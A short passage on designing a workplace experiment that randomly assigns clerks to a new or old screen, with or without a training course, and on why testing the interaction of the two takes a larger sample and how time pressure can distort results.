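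A large employer could run the experiment by randomly dividing its clerks into four groups: the old screen or a new one, with or without a course. All the clerks would then face the same planted errors and the same harmless requests that look odd. The employer would first estimate the average effects of the course and the screen. Testing whether one changes the effect of the other takes about four times as many clerks for an effect of the same size, so a single workplace probably couldn't do it.

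The order of the changes also matters when a shop evaluates a course. If clerks have ten seconds for each request during the test, the shop could reject training that would have worked well at a better-run desk.
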